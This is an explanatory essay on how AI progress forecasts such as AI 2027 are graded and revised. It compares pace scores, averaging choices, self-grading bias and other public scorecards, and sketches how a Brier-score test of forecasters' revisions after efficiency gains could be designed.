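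By Todd's account, AI company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, but their predictions were roughly right if "six months" was read as six to 18 months. He says his own forecasts were too low partly because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fade, so he often chose a number halfway between what each outcome implied. That was a reasonable hedge between a one-time gain and a lasting change in the rate of progress, but it was too low because the change lasted.

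### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario makes many connected predictions, so readers can compare its pace with that of real events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace. If the scenario expected something to take six months and it took twelve, the pace is 50 per cent. The combined pace was about 65 per cent, a figure AI Futures Project repeated in its April update.

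A measured pace can be turned into a new date by lengthening the scenario's timeline in proportion. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI taking over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. The group's own estimate was somewhat later, mid-2028, because it expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow.

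Individual results vary widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. It predicted that models would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best scored 74.5 per cent.

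The score also depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then across them, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The group preferred the lower range because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which it considered a less central measure of progress.

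In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note to the post that newer data suggested about 75 per cent. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. On the same stretched calendar, this range puts the automation of coding between about March and October 2027. Kokotajlo used 75 per cent and moved his forecast one month earlier as a result.

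Only part of the rise from 65 per cent reflects faster progress, because the list of predictions changed too. The group dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025 as out of date. The benchmark predictions included the disappointing SWE-bench result, and removing it raises the average. Progress in computing power had been mostly on pace, so removing those predictions probably lowers the average. Measuring how much the pace itself changed would require recalculating both grades on the same list.

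A measure of pace also can't account for predicted events that don't happen. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing the acquisition of computing power in mid-2026, and the group found no sign of either. Extending the scenario's timeline treats these events as delayed, when history may instead have taken a different course.

One important measure, AI's contribution to the speed of software research, was among those furthest behind *AI 2027* in August, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario if METR was right about Anthropic. Much of the change probably came from replacing a rough guess with METR's better-informed but still uncertain estimate, rather than from actual growth over those three months.

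Critics who use other measures reach the opposite conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the *AI 2027* scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. The length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario projected. METR's time horizons may therefore overstate progress on messy everyday work. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, whose progress led the AI Futures Project to revise its dates.

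### Who grades, and against what

The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, chose the measures and graded the result. Forecasters who grade themselves can favour their own work without intending to, by dropping a prediction that now seems badly worded or choosing an averaging method that raises their grade. But the group preferred the averaging method that gave it the lower grade, and it published its predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet for others to check.

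Its largest error was about public attention to AI, which it measured by how many Americans name technology as the country's main problem. Kokotajlo and his colleagues felt that AI had become much more prominent even though the survey result had not changed, and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. One reader objected that their impression came from the people they happened to meet. The authors kept the measure in the grade, and one of them agreed in the discussion that outsiders should trust it over the authors' impressions.

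Mistakes in the original forecast also complicate scoring. The graph of time horizons that the group published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress in 2025 ran at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical path from the model behind it. The second figure is the better measure of the model's accuracy, although readers who relied on the graph in 2025 got a forecast that was much too fast.

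Sometimes a question has to be voided because its subject no longer exists. The AI Digest voided its question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories in April 2025. People who report forecasts also sometimes misread them. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel had estimated what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the first version of the report presented as the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

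Conditions attached to a forecast can also make it impossible to score. The AI Futures Project's dates now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't arrive in 2027, the group could attribute the miss to Anthropic's postponed training run, although it estimates the effect of the postponement at only two or three days in its own model.

Other public scorecards have similar strengths and weaknesses. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions since 2018. The predictions didn't include probabilities, so they have no Brier score, and a success rate of about half could reflect either poor judgement or a preference for bold predictions. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), written by an outside reader, grades the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and states in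 advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to shift the standard later. The essay's clearest miss was its prediction that open-source models would fade.

### Has anyone scored revisions after an efficiency gain?

None of these records scores revisions that forecasters made because AI had become cheaper or more efficient. Sarma and colleagues argue more broadly that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whether its probabilities are reliable.

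A proper test needs a forecast dated shortly before the release, another from the same person shortly after it, the person's stated reason for the change, and a question that later resolves. Suppose that on 19 January 2025 a forecaster gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would score above 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, then raised it to 60 per cent on 29 January and cited R1's training method. AI reached 40.7 per cent, so the revision would have improved the forecaster's Brier score from 0.72 to 0.32. Without the stated reason, we couldn't tell whether the forecaster was responding to R1 or to something else. Forecasters who saw the same news and did not revise would make a useful comparison group.

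Each existing source lacks at least one of these. The AI Futures Project explains its revisions but has never cited a cheap model as the reason for one, and the milestones it forecasts haven't arrived. Metaculus publishes a continuous record of its median, but without reasons. LEAP comes closest, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But the two answers were nine months apart, so any news in that time could have caused the changes, and the question won't resolve until 2040.

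Such a test would also need many questions. Suppose a release leads forecasters to move from 50 to 60 per cent, and 60 per cent is the correct probability. The revision improves the expected Brier score by only 0.02, but the score on any one question improves by 0.18 or worsens by 0.22. Distinguishing that benefit from luck would take nearly 400 independent questions. If the correct revision were from 50 to 80 per cent, about 30 would be enough.

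Questions about the same release are not independent, so a researcher would have to combine many releases. Few questions have resolved, too. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that of 111 AI questions commissioned in 2019, 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

Asking questions that include cost, such as the price of reaching a given benchmark score a year later, could make the test easier, because an efficiency gain should affect those forecasts most and soonest. LEAP already has a long-range question of this kind. Its definition of artificial general intelligence requires the system to cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, so a cheaper model could bring that milestone closer without being any more capable.
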